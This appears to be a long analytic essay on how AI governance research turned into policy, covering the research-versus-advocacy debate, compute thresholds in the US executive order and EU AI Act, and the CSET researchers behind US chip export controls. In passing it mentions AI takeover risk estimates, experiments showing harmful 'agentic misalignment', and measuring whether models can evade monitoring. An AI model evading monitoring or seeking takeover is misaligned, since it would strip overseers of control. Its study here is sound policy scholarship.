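# How AI strategy research became government policy: cases, delays and credit

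## The charge that research replaces action, and what would answer it

AI governance covers the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Part of the field concentrates on catastrophes, such as AI helping someone make a weapon or escaping human control. Many people in that part do research, some of it far removed from lawmaking. Strategy research, the most abstract kind, is desk work to identify which high-level goals would make the arrival of advanced AI go better. Critics, several of them inside the field, complain that this work has replaced efforts to persuade people in power to act.

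Five recent measures are relevant to the charge that research replaces action, because each arguably started as research. Some laws now impose duties on developers once a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes a set amount. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips abroad. Governments and companies test whether models can do dangerous things. AI companies have promised to stop work if a model reaches a stated capability and stated protections are not in place. Several countries have founded AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

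### Five stages from a question to a rule

In early 2022, Sam Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* laid out the field for newcomers. ("Longtermist" means that concern for the very distant future motivates the people involved.) It arranged their work on a spectrum from foundational to applied, with strategy research at the foundational end. Strategy research includes forecasting when AI will transform society. If that will happen soon, slowly training a large body of experts looks like a poor plan.

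Tactics researchers look for ways to reach a goal that strategy research has identified. Clarke's examples include the Windfall Clause, a scheme for spreading the benefits of AI widely that would also weaken developers' incentive to race each other. Policy development then turns a plan into a precise request worded for the office that will receive it, as in a white paper on how governments could monitor AI development. Advocates decide who should make the request, to whom, and when. The British think tank CLTR did this when it urged that AI be kept out of the systems that command nuclear weapons. Civil servants then implement the policy, or employees do if it is a company's own, as at OpenAI and DeepMind.

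Clarke thought the later stages of this process could lead back to earlier ones. Advocates learn things in meetings that require drafters to revise their work, and a small loophole can make a regulation useless, so the late stages need as much thought as the early ones.

Clarke guessed that only about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term. A commenter on the post doubted that any idea in AI governance had gone all the way from research to government policy. The commenter asked for case studies of an idea that had, and suggested looking in climate policy or nuclear risk. The doubt was reasonable in January 2022, about nine months before the US government introduced broad controls on advanced chips.

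### The case for fewer papers

Jason Green-Lowe (2025) made the charge at length in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a sequence of seven posts. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, and the first post was partly an appeal for donations, so he had an interest in the conclusion. He argues that the value of the field's work is roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. When P is close to zero, raising Q achieves almost nothing.

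To find out how the field divided its effort between research and advocacy, Green-Lowe sorted staff at relevant organisations by job title, using the organisations' public websites and some information from LinkedIn. He classed researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors, government relations staff and people in similar roles as advocates. He split managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation mostly did. He counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates working on US AI governance, a ratio of about 3.6 to one. He compiled the list in a few hours and did not publish it, offering to show it only case by case.

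Green-Lowe tried to allow for the fact that some researchers also talk to officials. If 200 researchers each spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, and are half as effective as professionals, they add the equivalent of ten advocates. The ratio of researchers to advocates then becomes 180 to 65, still nearly three to one.

Including the people he left out would not change the result much. He excluded CAIP's own ten staff, who expected to lose their jobs, and the 22 people at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Counting all ten CAIP staff as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Counting Epoch's 22 as researchers would instead raise it to about 4.0. He counted only US staff, so he also left out three British research groups with 64 research positions between them, although their work often applies to the United States.

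Another omission probably does. Green-Lowe did not count government employees or technical alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The count therefore leaves out a policy researcher who takes a government job and writes the rule there, and an engineer whose test a government later adopts, though both are possible routes from research to policy. It covers only people who try to persuade government from outside.

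Green-Lowe also makes a more general argument about staffing, which doesn't depend on the count. He argues that support staff contribute by making the core team more productive, so they contribute less when that team is small. His example is a 300-acre building site. If the site has a thousand workers, it makes sense for one of them to survey the land full-time, since every carpenter gains a little from the survey. It makes no sense if there are two workers, because the surveyor can help only one carpenter.

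He gives no formula, but a simple one can express his point. Suppose that *n* advocates each achieve one unit of policy change a year, and that each of *s* researchers raises every advocate's output by a fraction *r*. Total output is *n*(1 + *rs*). One more researcher adds *rn*, while one more advocate adds 1 + *rs*. The researcher is the better hire only if *r*(*n* − *s*) is greater than 1, which is impossible while researchers outnumber advocates, however good the research is.

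The conclusion follows if the model fits, but the value of *n* is doubtful because the model assumes that research has effects only through today's outside advocates. A paper can have any number of readers, and it remains available after publication. An official may find it unprompted three years later, or its author may take a job in the official's office. If that happens often, the number of people who benefit from the research is much larger than 55.75, and Green-Lowe's ratio loses most of its force. How often it happens is an empirical question that can't be answered from staffing figures.

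Green-Lowe thinks the chain from research to policy usually breaks. He ranks work by its distance from the person who can change a developer's incentives. Legislators and regulators are at zero, advocates at one, people who draft bills at two, and commentary on proposals at three, with general theory further away. One of his examples of work at three is arguing over how many floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit of training compute) a legal threshold should specify. This example is useful because governments had already written such numbers into law or later did so, and one can check where the numbers came from.

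Charbel-Raphaël Segerie makes a recent version of this charge in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He heads CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that briefs officials, and he tells readers to discount his view for that reason. He argues that the field already knows many useful measures that nobody enforces. The ratings group SaferAI gave the highest-scoring AI company 35% for its handling of risk, and a company that copied every good practice found in the industry would score 59%. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, a cheap and familiar precaution against engineered pathogens, is still not mandatory.

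Segerie's explanation is that the people in charge do not believe in the danger, mostly because nobody has talked to them about it. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies and 12 with civil society. Segerie puts the governance field at about 500 people and would like one advocate for each researcher, perhaps three. He also thinks status is part of the problem, because people in the field admire novelty, while officials are persuaded by hearing the same point repeatedly from several people who seem independent of each other.

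Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. Segerie reported that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A reader who used an AI model to search for the idea rather than the word found that 108 submissions, or 7%, raised loss of control or something close to it. Segerie accepted this, but maintained that fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or human disempowerment. He also relied on a forecast by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now, and 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. Greenblatt has since raised the second figure to about 19%. These are one person's guesses, though the gap between the two figures is still large.

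There is better evidence that lawmakers and their staff will meet advocates who ask. Alfour reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign. An advocate who writes as Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, and recounted them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023). The vast majority of the AI governance colleagues Orpheus asked had never spoken to a congressional staffer. In the comments, John Wentworth, a technical alignment researcher, asked what such people do all day. To Wentworth, governance was appealing as an approach to AI safety because it was supposed to lack execution rather than research.

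Neither Green-Lowe nor Segerie wants research to end. Green-Lowe grants that a new field needs abstract work but argues that this one has largely finished it. In all his presentations, Segerie shows policymakers a paper on "agentic misalignment", an experiment that demonstrates harmful behaviour by AI models. They disagree with the researchers about how to balance research with action, and above all about when the field knew enough to ask for something.

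### What there was to ask for

Green-Lowe does not dwell on what Q × P implies when a policy would make matters worse. Q is then negative, so raising P increases the harm. Luke Muehlhauser feared something like this in 2021, when he led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of the field. He described Open Philanthropy's position that year in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*.

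Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues, and they rarely agreed on which would do more good than harm. They were divided even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the danger. A movement this divided has trouble lobbying for anything, because some of its members would expect success to backfire. He also wanted to spend more money than he could find good uses for, which he blamed on a shortage of suitable people, the lack of clear goals, and the difficulty of designing research projects that outsiders could take on. He advised people to spend years building credibility in government or industry, so that they could help put good ideas into effect once it was clearer which ideas were good.

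The essay also partly supports the critics. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried for years to work out which goals to pursue, and he was not sure they had made much progress. The exceptions he listed included work on the semiconductor supply chain by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

Two years later, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that "much has changed" and listed a dozen measures that he thought would probably lower the risk. Developers would need a licence to build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and an independent auditor would take part in testing them. The government would track advanced chips and license large clusters of them. Developers would report certain incidents and protect their models from theft. Muehlhauser warned that none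 of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do net harm, and that to his knowledge nobody had worked one out in enough detail to put it into effect immediately.

To the critics, this was late and timid. Green-Lowe replied in 2025 that tentativeness no longer suited the evidence. He argued that making a developer consult at least one other party, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model is clearly better than letting it consult nobody, and that this needed no further study. But the charge against the early researchers holds only if someone in 2018 could have known what to ask for, and his argument about 2025 does not show that.

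One anecdote suggests that the lack of requests did harm. A participant in the discussion under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* knew of someone who was gaining influence inside government but quit to do research, because the field had almost nothing for that person to ask the federal government for. This is a single second-hand story, but if it is typical, then having influence without policies to request was also a failure in those years, and an extra advocate would have met the same difficulty.

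### Research or ChatGPT

Muehlhauser did not explain what had changed between his two essays, but commenters in the same discussion offered three explanations. One thought, and said Muehlhauser thought too, that the field had known of few policies worth requesting until basic strategy research recently supplied some. Another thought the cause was ChatGPT and GPT-4, which drew public attention, made concern about AI safety respectable, and led officials to suddenly want suggestions. Orpheus doubted that there had been much intellectual progress, and thought that people were now sharing ideas they already had and that Muehlhauser's dozen proposals were only headings, far from the text of a bill.

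Muehlhauser's post fits the second and third accounts fairly well. He said that none of the ideas was original to him, and that he was publishing them because many people had been asking for them since the recent advances. This suggests that the ideas already existed and demand for them rose suddenly. The post doesn't establish where the ideas came from, but someone must have developed them before the demand arose. ChatGPT also can't explain the American chip controls, which came out in October 2022, because OpenAI didn't release it until the end of November.

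The political scientist John Kingdon described the general pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how subjects reach the US government's agenda. Problems catch officials' attention at one pace, specialists refine proposals at another, and the political mood follows elections and public opinion. These three streams usually run separately. A policy window is a short period when they meet and officials are ready to adopt a proposal that somebody has already prepared. Kingdon called people who wait for such windows with a proposal in hand "policy entrepreneurs". Officials rarely have time to commission a new proposal before the window closes.

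Both sides can cite Kingdon's theory of policy windows. A reader of Segerie's post objected that plans are mostly useful after a shock, when governments look for whatever is available, which would favour writing the plans now. Segerie answered that governments pick up plans that already have champions, and that worse ideas win by default when nobody has built support beforehand. Green-Lowe also infers from the theory that a mediocre policy with a strong coalition in a month of heavy news coverage will beat an excellent one with neither. If so, having a policy ready when a window opens matters far more than polishing it. This counts heavily against writing a fifth paper on a subject, but much less against writing the first.

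### What a counterexample must show

A case that answers the charge has to meet three conditions. The first is that somebody wrote the idea down before officials wanted it. Governments commission much research, and consultants will justify decisions that ministers have already made, so a report written after the request doesn't show whether desk research can lead policy. The earlier document must also be specific. A general remark that governments should watch large AI projects is not yet a proposal to regulate models above a stated amount of compute.

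There must also be a traceable route from the document to the decision. This could be a citation in the text of a rule, an author who joined the office that wrote it, or an official who recalls where the idea came from. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because two people who face the same problem often reach the same answer. The public record is also lopsided. *The invisible side of AI governance* (Segerie, 2026) observes that most strategic writing on the forum LessWrong describes press work, statements and open letters, and neglects the work done inside ministries and international bodies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Segerie quotes elsewhere, notes that several groups often tell officials the same thing independently, and that their agreement is part of what persuades officials. A missing trail may therefore mean only that the people involved kept quiet, and an unusually clear one may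 partly reflect participants' readiness to write about their own role.

Finally, the resulting rule or institution must have changed what someone had to do. A rule that makes a company get a licence before it ships a chip meets this standard. ControlAI's 112 supporters are not yet a policy success by this standard, because signing a campaign statement doesn't require a lawmaker to do anything new. Voluntary promises, which AI companies can rewrite, are harder to classify, and so are institutes that can test a model only if its developer agrees. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that very few laws required any particular behaviour from AI developers, and the closest recent example he could think of was the Take It Down Act, which deals with a single kind of harm. He was considering laws that bind developers directly, so he did not count the chip controls, which bind sellers.

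A successful case answers one version of the charge better than the other. The commenter of 2022 doubted that any idea had gone from research to policy, and one good example is enough to answer that. Green-Lowe makes a claim about the next person the field hires, and he can point to a long list of well-researched policies that nobody has adopted. Answering him requires knowing how many ideas became policy, how long they took, and whether officials would have made the same rule without them.

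## Compute thresholds: how a research measure became a legal trigger

A compute threshold is a legal threshold expressed as a number of computing operations. The executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 set one at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets one at 10^25. Green-Lowe placed arguments over what the number should be three steps away from anyone who can change a developer's incentives.

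### Why count operations

A developer needs algorithms, data and compute to build a model. ("Compute" can mean either the chips or the work they do.) Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, names four properties that make compute easier for governments to control. Governments can detect a large training run, because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. They can deny chips to a particular user, which is hardly possible with a published algorithm. They can count both the chips and the operations. The fourth property is that few companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced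 machines that TSMC uses to print them. Limits on chip sales depend on denial and on the small number of suppliers, while a threshold depends mainly on counting.

In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave further reasons to use compute thresholds in law. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. A company could tune a model to score badly on a particular test without making it much weaker, but cutting training compute to stay under a threshold will usually produce a weaker model. The cost of training rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. And a cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

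The connection between compute and danger is less certain. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute rises, but its practical abilities can appear more abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article that Heim co-wrote, gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, since a nearly right answer still counts as wrong. The article replies that a nearly right answer is often useless. Either way, a regulator can use the amount of compute to estimate roughly how good a model will be in general, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

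### From a chart to a cut-off

Researchers measured training compute before anyone proposed regulating with it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many operations developers had used to train well-known systems since 2012. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, and had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. OpenAI counted the compute used to train a single model, as the later laws do, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre, because it expected that number to correlate best with how powerful the best models were. It also noted that algorithms and data are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable".

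The post said that governments should prepare for much more capable systems, but it did not propose any regulation. It specifically suggested that governments consider more funding for academic AI research, which was becoming expensive.

Training compute turned out to grow more slowly than OpenAI's trend suggested. By OpenAI's figures, AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations, which puts AlphaGo Zero at roughly 1.5 × 10^23. If the largest runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months, one would have passed 10^26 in 2020. As of April 2024, Heim knew of no public model that had. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla, Heim and colleagues had repeated the analysis with more systems over a longer period and found a doubling time of a little under six months. Sevilla also helped found Epoch AI, whose public database estimates the training compute of individual models. People drafting a rule can use these estimates to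 see which existing models a proposed threshold would cover.

The idea that governments should do the measuring came from *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who had helped with OpenAI's post, was by then at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted governments to build a permanent capacity to track AI, for instance by testing commercial face-recognition systems for bias. Compute comes up in the last of their eight suggested pilot projects, in which governments would monitor who controls the talent, computing resources and data behind AI progress, partly to learn which companies they would need to regulate.

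This differs considerably from a compute threshold. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test products that any customer could buy, and did not want them to seek privileged access to companies' information. The executive order later required companies to report on models they had not yet released or even trained. The 2021 paper is therefore a forerunner only in a general sense, and it does not qualify as a counterexample, which should start from a specific written proposal.

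*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, comes much closer. Whittlestone was again a co-author, and others worked at AI companies. The paper proposed safety standards for frontier models, duties to register and report, and a regulator with enforcement powers. It suggested training compute above some amount, "for example" 10^26 operations, as a simple way to define which models the rules would cover. It therefore included both the idea and the number less than four months before the executive order.

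Four months is a short delay, and officials were already looking for ideas. The White House announced voluntary promises by AI companies that same July. In Kingdon's terms, the paper came out after the policy window had opened. Its authors could publish quickly because the measurements already existed, which may be the better argument for the earlier research.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in February 2024 and Heim's article in April. Both explain the thresholds, but their publication can't have led to them, because the order had already been issued and European negotiators had already agreed on their own threshold. Publication dates may understate the researchers' influence, though. Heim says his article draws on a year of discussions with governments, think tanks and others, which would have begun about six months before the order.

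### The arithmetic of 10^26

The usual estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work again, so the total is three times two, or six. OpenAI used the same factors of two and three in 2018. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent ones do, *N* counts only those.

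Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European threshold and 38% of the American one. Meta would have needed to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

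Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converted the thresholds into training costs. He assumed that a developer trains on Nvidia's H100 chips using 8-bit numbers, at which each chip can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. He also assumed that the developer achieves 40% of that speed, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, and pays $2 per chip per hour. He then added 50% to the cost to cover crashes and bugs. The row for Llama uses his assumptions and the figure above.

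| | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | With 50% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 3.5 million | $6.9 million | $10.4 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 million | $26 million | $40 million |
| US threshold | 10^26 | 35 million | $69 million | $104 million |

Meta's reported chip use suggests that the table's cost estimates are too low. Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, more than double the table's estimate, largely because it trained with 16-bit numbers, which the chip handles at half the speed of 8-bit numbers. At Meta's rate, 10^26 operations would take about 81 million H100-hours and cost $160 million. The 16,000 chips that Meta used would need seven months.

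Clark predicted from his own figures that the European Union would end up regulating many more companies than it had expected. He thought very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent $10 million, probably including Mistral in France. The American threshold has also become small by the standards of the largest developers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough for more than 90 runs of 10^26 operations at Clark's higher price.

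### Two governments choose a number

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about any current or planned training of a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Heim found that one existing model appeared to exceed the biological threshold. No publicly known model had reached 10^26, so the main threshold applied to future models.

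Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At 40% efficiency, a cluster of that size would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in 29 days. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) mistakenly described that threshold as 10^26 operations per second; it is the total number of operations used in training.

The order gave no source or reasoning for 10^26. It made the number provisional and told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date. The closest published precedent is the example in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but a match between two round numbers is weak evidence that one came from the other. Both groups of writers may have wanted a figure a little above the training compute of the largest models of 2023, and 10^26 is the obvious choice.

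The evidence about the reporting duty itself is better. In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large American research institute with close ties to the military, had played a key role in drafting the order, and that the provisions RAND had advanced included the reporting requirements for the most powerful models. Politico's sources were a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House until 2022, and RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. If the report is right, people at a research institute helped to write the duty into the order, which is the kind of traceable route that a counterexample needs, although the report does not establish that RAND chose the 10^26 threshold.

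The origin of the European threshold is harder to trace. The European Commission's original proposal for an AI Act, in April 2021, had no compute threshold. Negotiators for the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on one in December 2023, in the final round of talks. Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission said at the time that the threshold would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It therefore covered the strongest models already on sale, unlike the American threshold, which covered none of them. The agreement came so soon after the executive order that the negotiators could have taken the idea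 of a threshold from Washington, or from the same researchers.

The American reporting requirement changed what companies had to do, but it lasted less than fifteen months. The administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to set up a permanent system of quarterly reports. The department had not finished the proposed rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on taking office in January 2025.

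The threshold has outlasted the order. The European duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Three US states now have laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Two of those laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use the 10^26 threshold.

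### What a fixed number misses

Critics were already attacking the figure in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill that combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million. KSL collected their arguments. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model that size. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere and had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, found "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers as a measure of risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, thought the metric had been proposed in good faith but was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models.

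Later events have strengthened Jernite's objection more than any other. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held for the 38 months from October 2023 to December 2026, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model from 2023 with 10^26 ÷ 2^(38/9), or about 5 × 10^24, operations, which is half the European threshold. Chips also provide more computation per dollar over time, so smaller companies can afford to cross any fixed threshold. The threshold therefore gradually covers more developers who can't do much harm and fewer of the models that would have worried the people who set it.

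Another difficulty is deciding which operations to count. Most of the compute in a traditional training run goes into pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. The model also uses compute each time it answers a question. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, while the AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Two people can therefore give different totals for the same model, and the threshold may fall between them.

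Reinforcement learning can add a great deal to a model's capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Anthropic did not run all the tests in the same way, so small gaps may mean little, but a count of pretraining operations would clearly have missed much of the improvement.

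These figures come from an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic about how to slow AI development if necessary. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital, he attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms and argued that training compute is no longer a good enough indicator of what a model can do.

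This is a serious problem for a rule like Biden's. If the order had survived, its 10^26 clause would not have required Anthropic to notify the government about most of its 2026 models, although they were much more capable than anything that existed when Biden signed the order. Counting training after pretraining would not help, because the figure already includes reinforcement learning and other later work, according to a clarification from Anthropic that forum user backslashN (2026) cited in *backslashN's Shortform*.

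The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, were probably exceptions, trained with more than 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold would still cover the most capable models but miss cheaper, slightly less capable ones. Nesov had supposed that Anthropic originally trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now put several of them below 10^26. Outsiders' estimates can evidently be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a regulator applying a compute threshold needs records from the developer or the cloud provider.

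### The case for a first filter

Defenders of thresholds had anticipated much of this. In 2024 Heim described a threshold as a trigger for closer examination, never as the sole basis for deciding which rules a model should face. Anthony Aguirre, head of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, accepted in KSL's report that the numbers did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing. In this view, a threshold works like a cheap medical screening test. It picks out a small group of models for more expensive tests, and those that pass can go on sale.

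This is a good answer to Horowitz, because the executive order would have required the developer of a model that might cure cancer to report it at 10^26 operations, but would not have made the model illegal. It is a weaker answer to Kaplan's figures. Further testing can clear a harmless model that the threshold caught by mistake, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that stayed below it. A threshold used as a first filter therefore has to be low enough to miss very few dangerous models, and by 2026 the American one was too high for that.

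The European threshold has held up better because it is ten times lower, so a Claude model that took somewhat less than 10^26 operations would still be well above it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that it judges comparably capable, and it can change the number without a new law. But each reduction covers more companies, which was already Clark's worry about 10^25. Heim was not convinced that regulators should automatically adjust thresholds as algorithms improve. One argument for leaving them unchanged is that the largest training runs tend to reach new capabilities first, which gives everyone else some warning before smaller developers catch up. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that argument, because some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were not above 10^26.

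Radar Digital reports that Anthropic would rather base limits on several measures together: what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI it does. The first two can't be measured until there is a model to test. Before a training run begins, a government still has little to go on except the developer's plans, and the planned amount of compute is the easiest part of those plans to check.

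## Chip export controls: researchers who took their idea into office

An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, or requires the seller to get a licence first. A compute threshold requires a developer to report a large training run, while an export control can prevent the run by denying the developer the chips. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department tried to do this to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. Officials would start from a presumption of denial for most applications.

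Several of the officials who wrote the rule had argued for something like it at a think tank two years earlier. But the rule differed from their published advice, especially on whether ordinary Chinese companies should be able to buy chips.

### Deny the tools, sell the chips

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run a research agency for the US intelligence services. CSET's chip researchers looked for "chokepoints", inputs that China needed and could buy only from the United States and its allies.

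Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, explained where the chokepoints were. As of 2019, 94 companies could make or planned to make chips with transistors of 180 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) or smaller. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make or planned to make them at 5 nm, then the most advanced size. Firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held more than 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, and China produced about 2% of it. ASML's best machines used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. China was heavily subsidising its chip factories, but they ran on imported machines.

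Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn wanted the three governments to refuse licences to export to China any lithography machine that could make chips at 45 nm or below. Exporters already needed licences, but officials usually granted them. Khan and Flynn estimated that refusals would eventually cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% after weighting for quality. They thought toolmakers would lose little in the long run, because the world would need as many chips as before and factories elsewhere would buy the machines.

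The researchers proposed restricting China's access to chipmaking tools while still selling it chips. Without the tools, China would have to keep buying advanced chips from democracies, which could then refuse to supply its army and surveillance agencies. Refusing all Chinese buyers would push ordinary companies towards Chinese factories and give those factories the customers they lacked.

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, expanded the argument into a set of options and compared four cut-offs. The boldest would block equipment for chips at 45 nm and below, but it would shut toolmakers out of a Chinese market projected at $9.6 billion in 2021, and China already had plenty of factories at that level. A 16 nm cut-off would put a market of only $1.1 billion at stake and leave China with chips about five times as costly for the same work as the best available. A 5 nm cut-off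 would cost toolmakers nothing and achieve little. Khan thought a cut-off at 28 or 16 nm would be easier to keep effective than one at 45 nm.

Khan's report includes a box titled "An AI Governance Proposal", where he suggested that sellers disclose who was buying AI chips and how many. Governments could then refuse chips to military projects, and to anyone developing AI so carelessly that competitors might neglect safety too. This is the part closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. The rest is mostly about weapons, surveillance and supply chains, and a reader could accept all of it without having a view on advanced AI.

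### The authors join the White House

Khan, Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had joined the Biden administration by 2021, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on AI, also joined. The commission, set up by Congress, recommended chip controls in its 2021 report. Matheny had been a commissioner, so the commission and CSET were not entirely independent.

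Buchanan began working on AI policy at Harvard in about 2016, when few people did, and while there wrote a primer on machine learning for policymakers. He then became a Georgetown professor and a CSET fellow, and argued in *Foreign Affairs* that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI. In government he was the National Security Council's director for technology and national security, and later the White House special adviser on AI. Matheny handled technology and national security at the council and at the White House science office. He left in 2022 to run RAND, which reportedly helped draft Biden's AI order.

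Chhabra, a former speechwriter who had co-written CSET reports, became the council's coordinator for technology and national security. Several former officials described him to The Wire China as a key architect of the policy because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. Khan helped design the controls. Green-Lowe's count would have excluded all four men because it left out government employees.

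During Biden's transition, the group already had instructions to work on equipment controls. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan backed the group, which later extended the plan to AI chips. By Christmas 2021, the plan was far enough along that Sullivan asked at a party why the United States wouldn't use the same legal tool on Russia, which was massing troops near Ukraine. The United States did so two months later, when Russia invaded.

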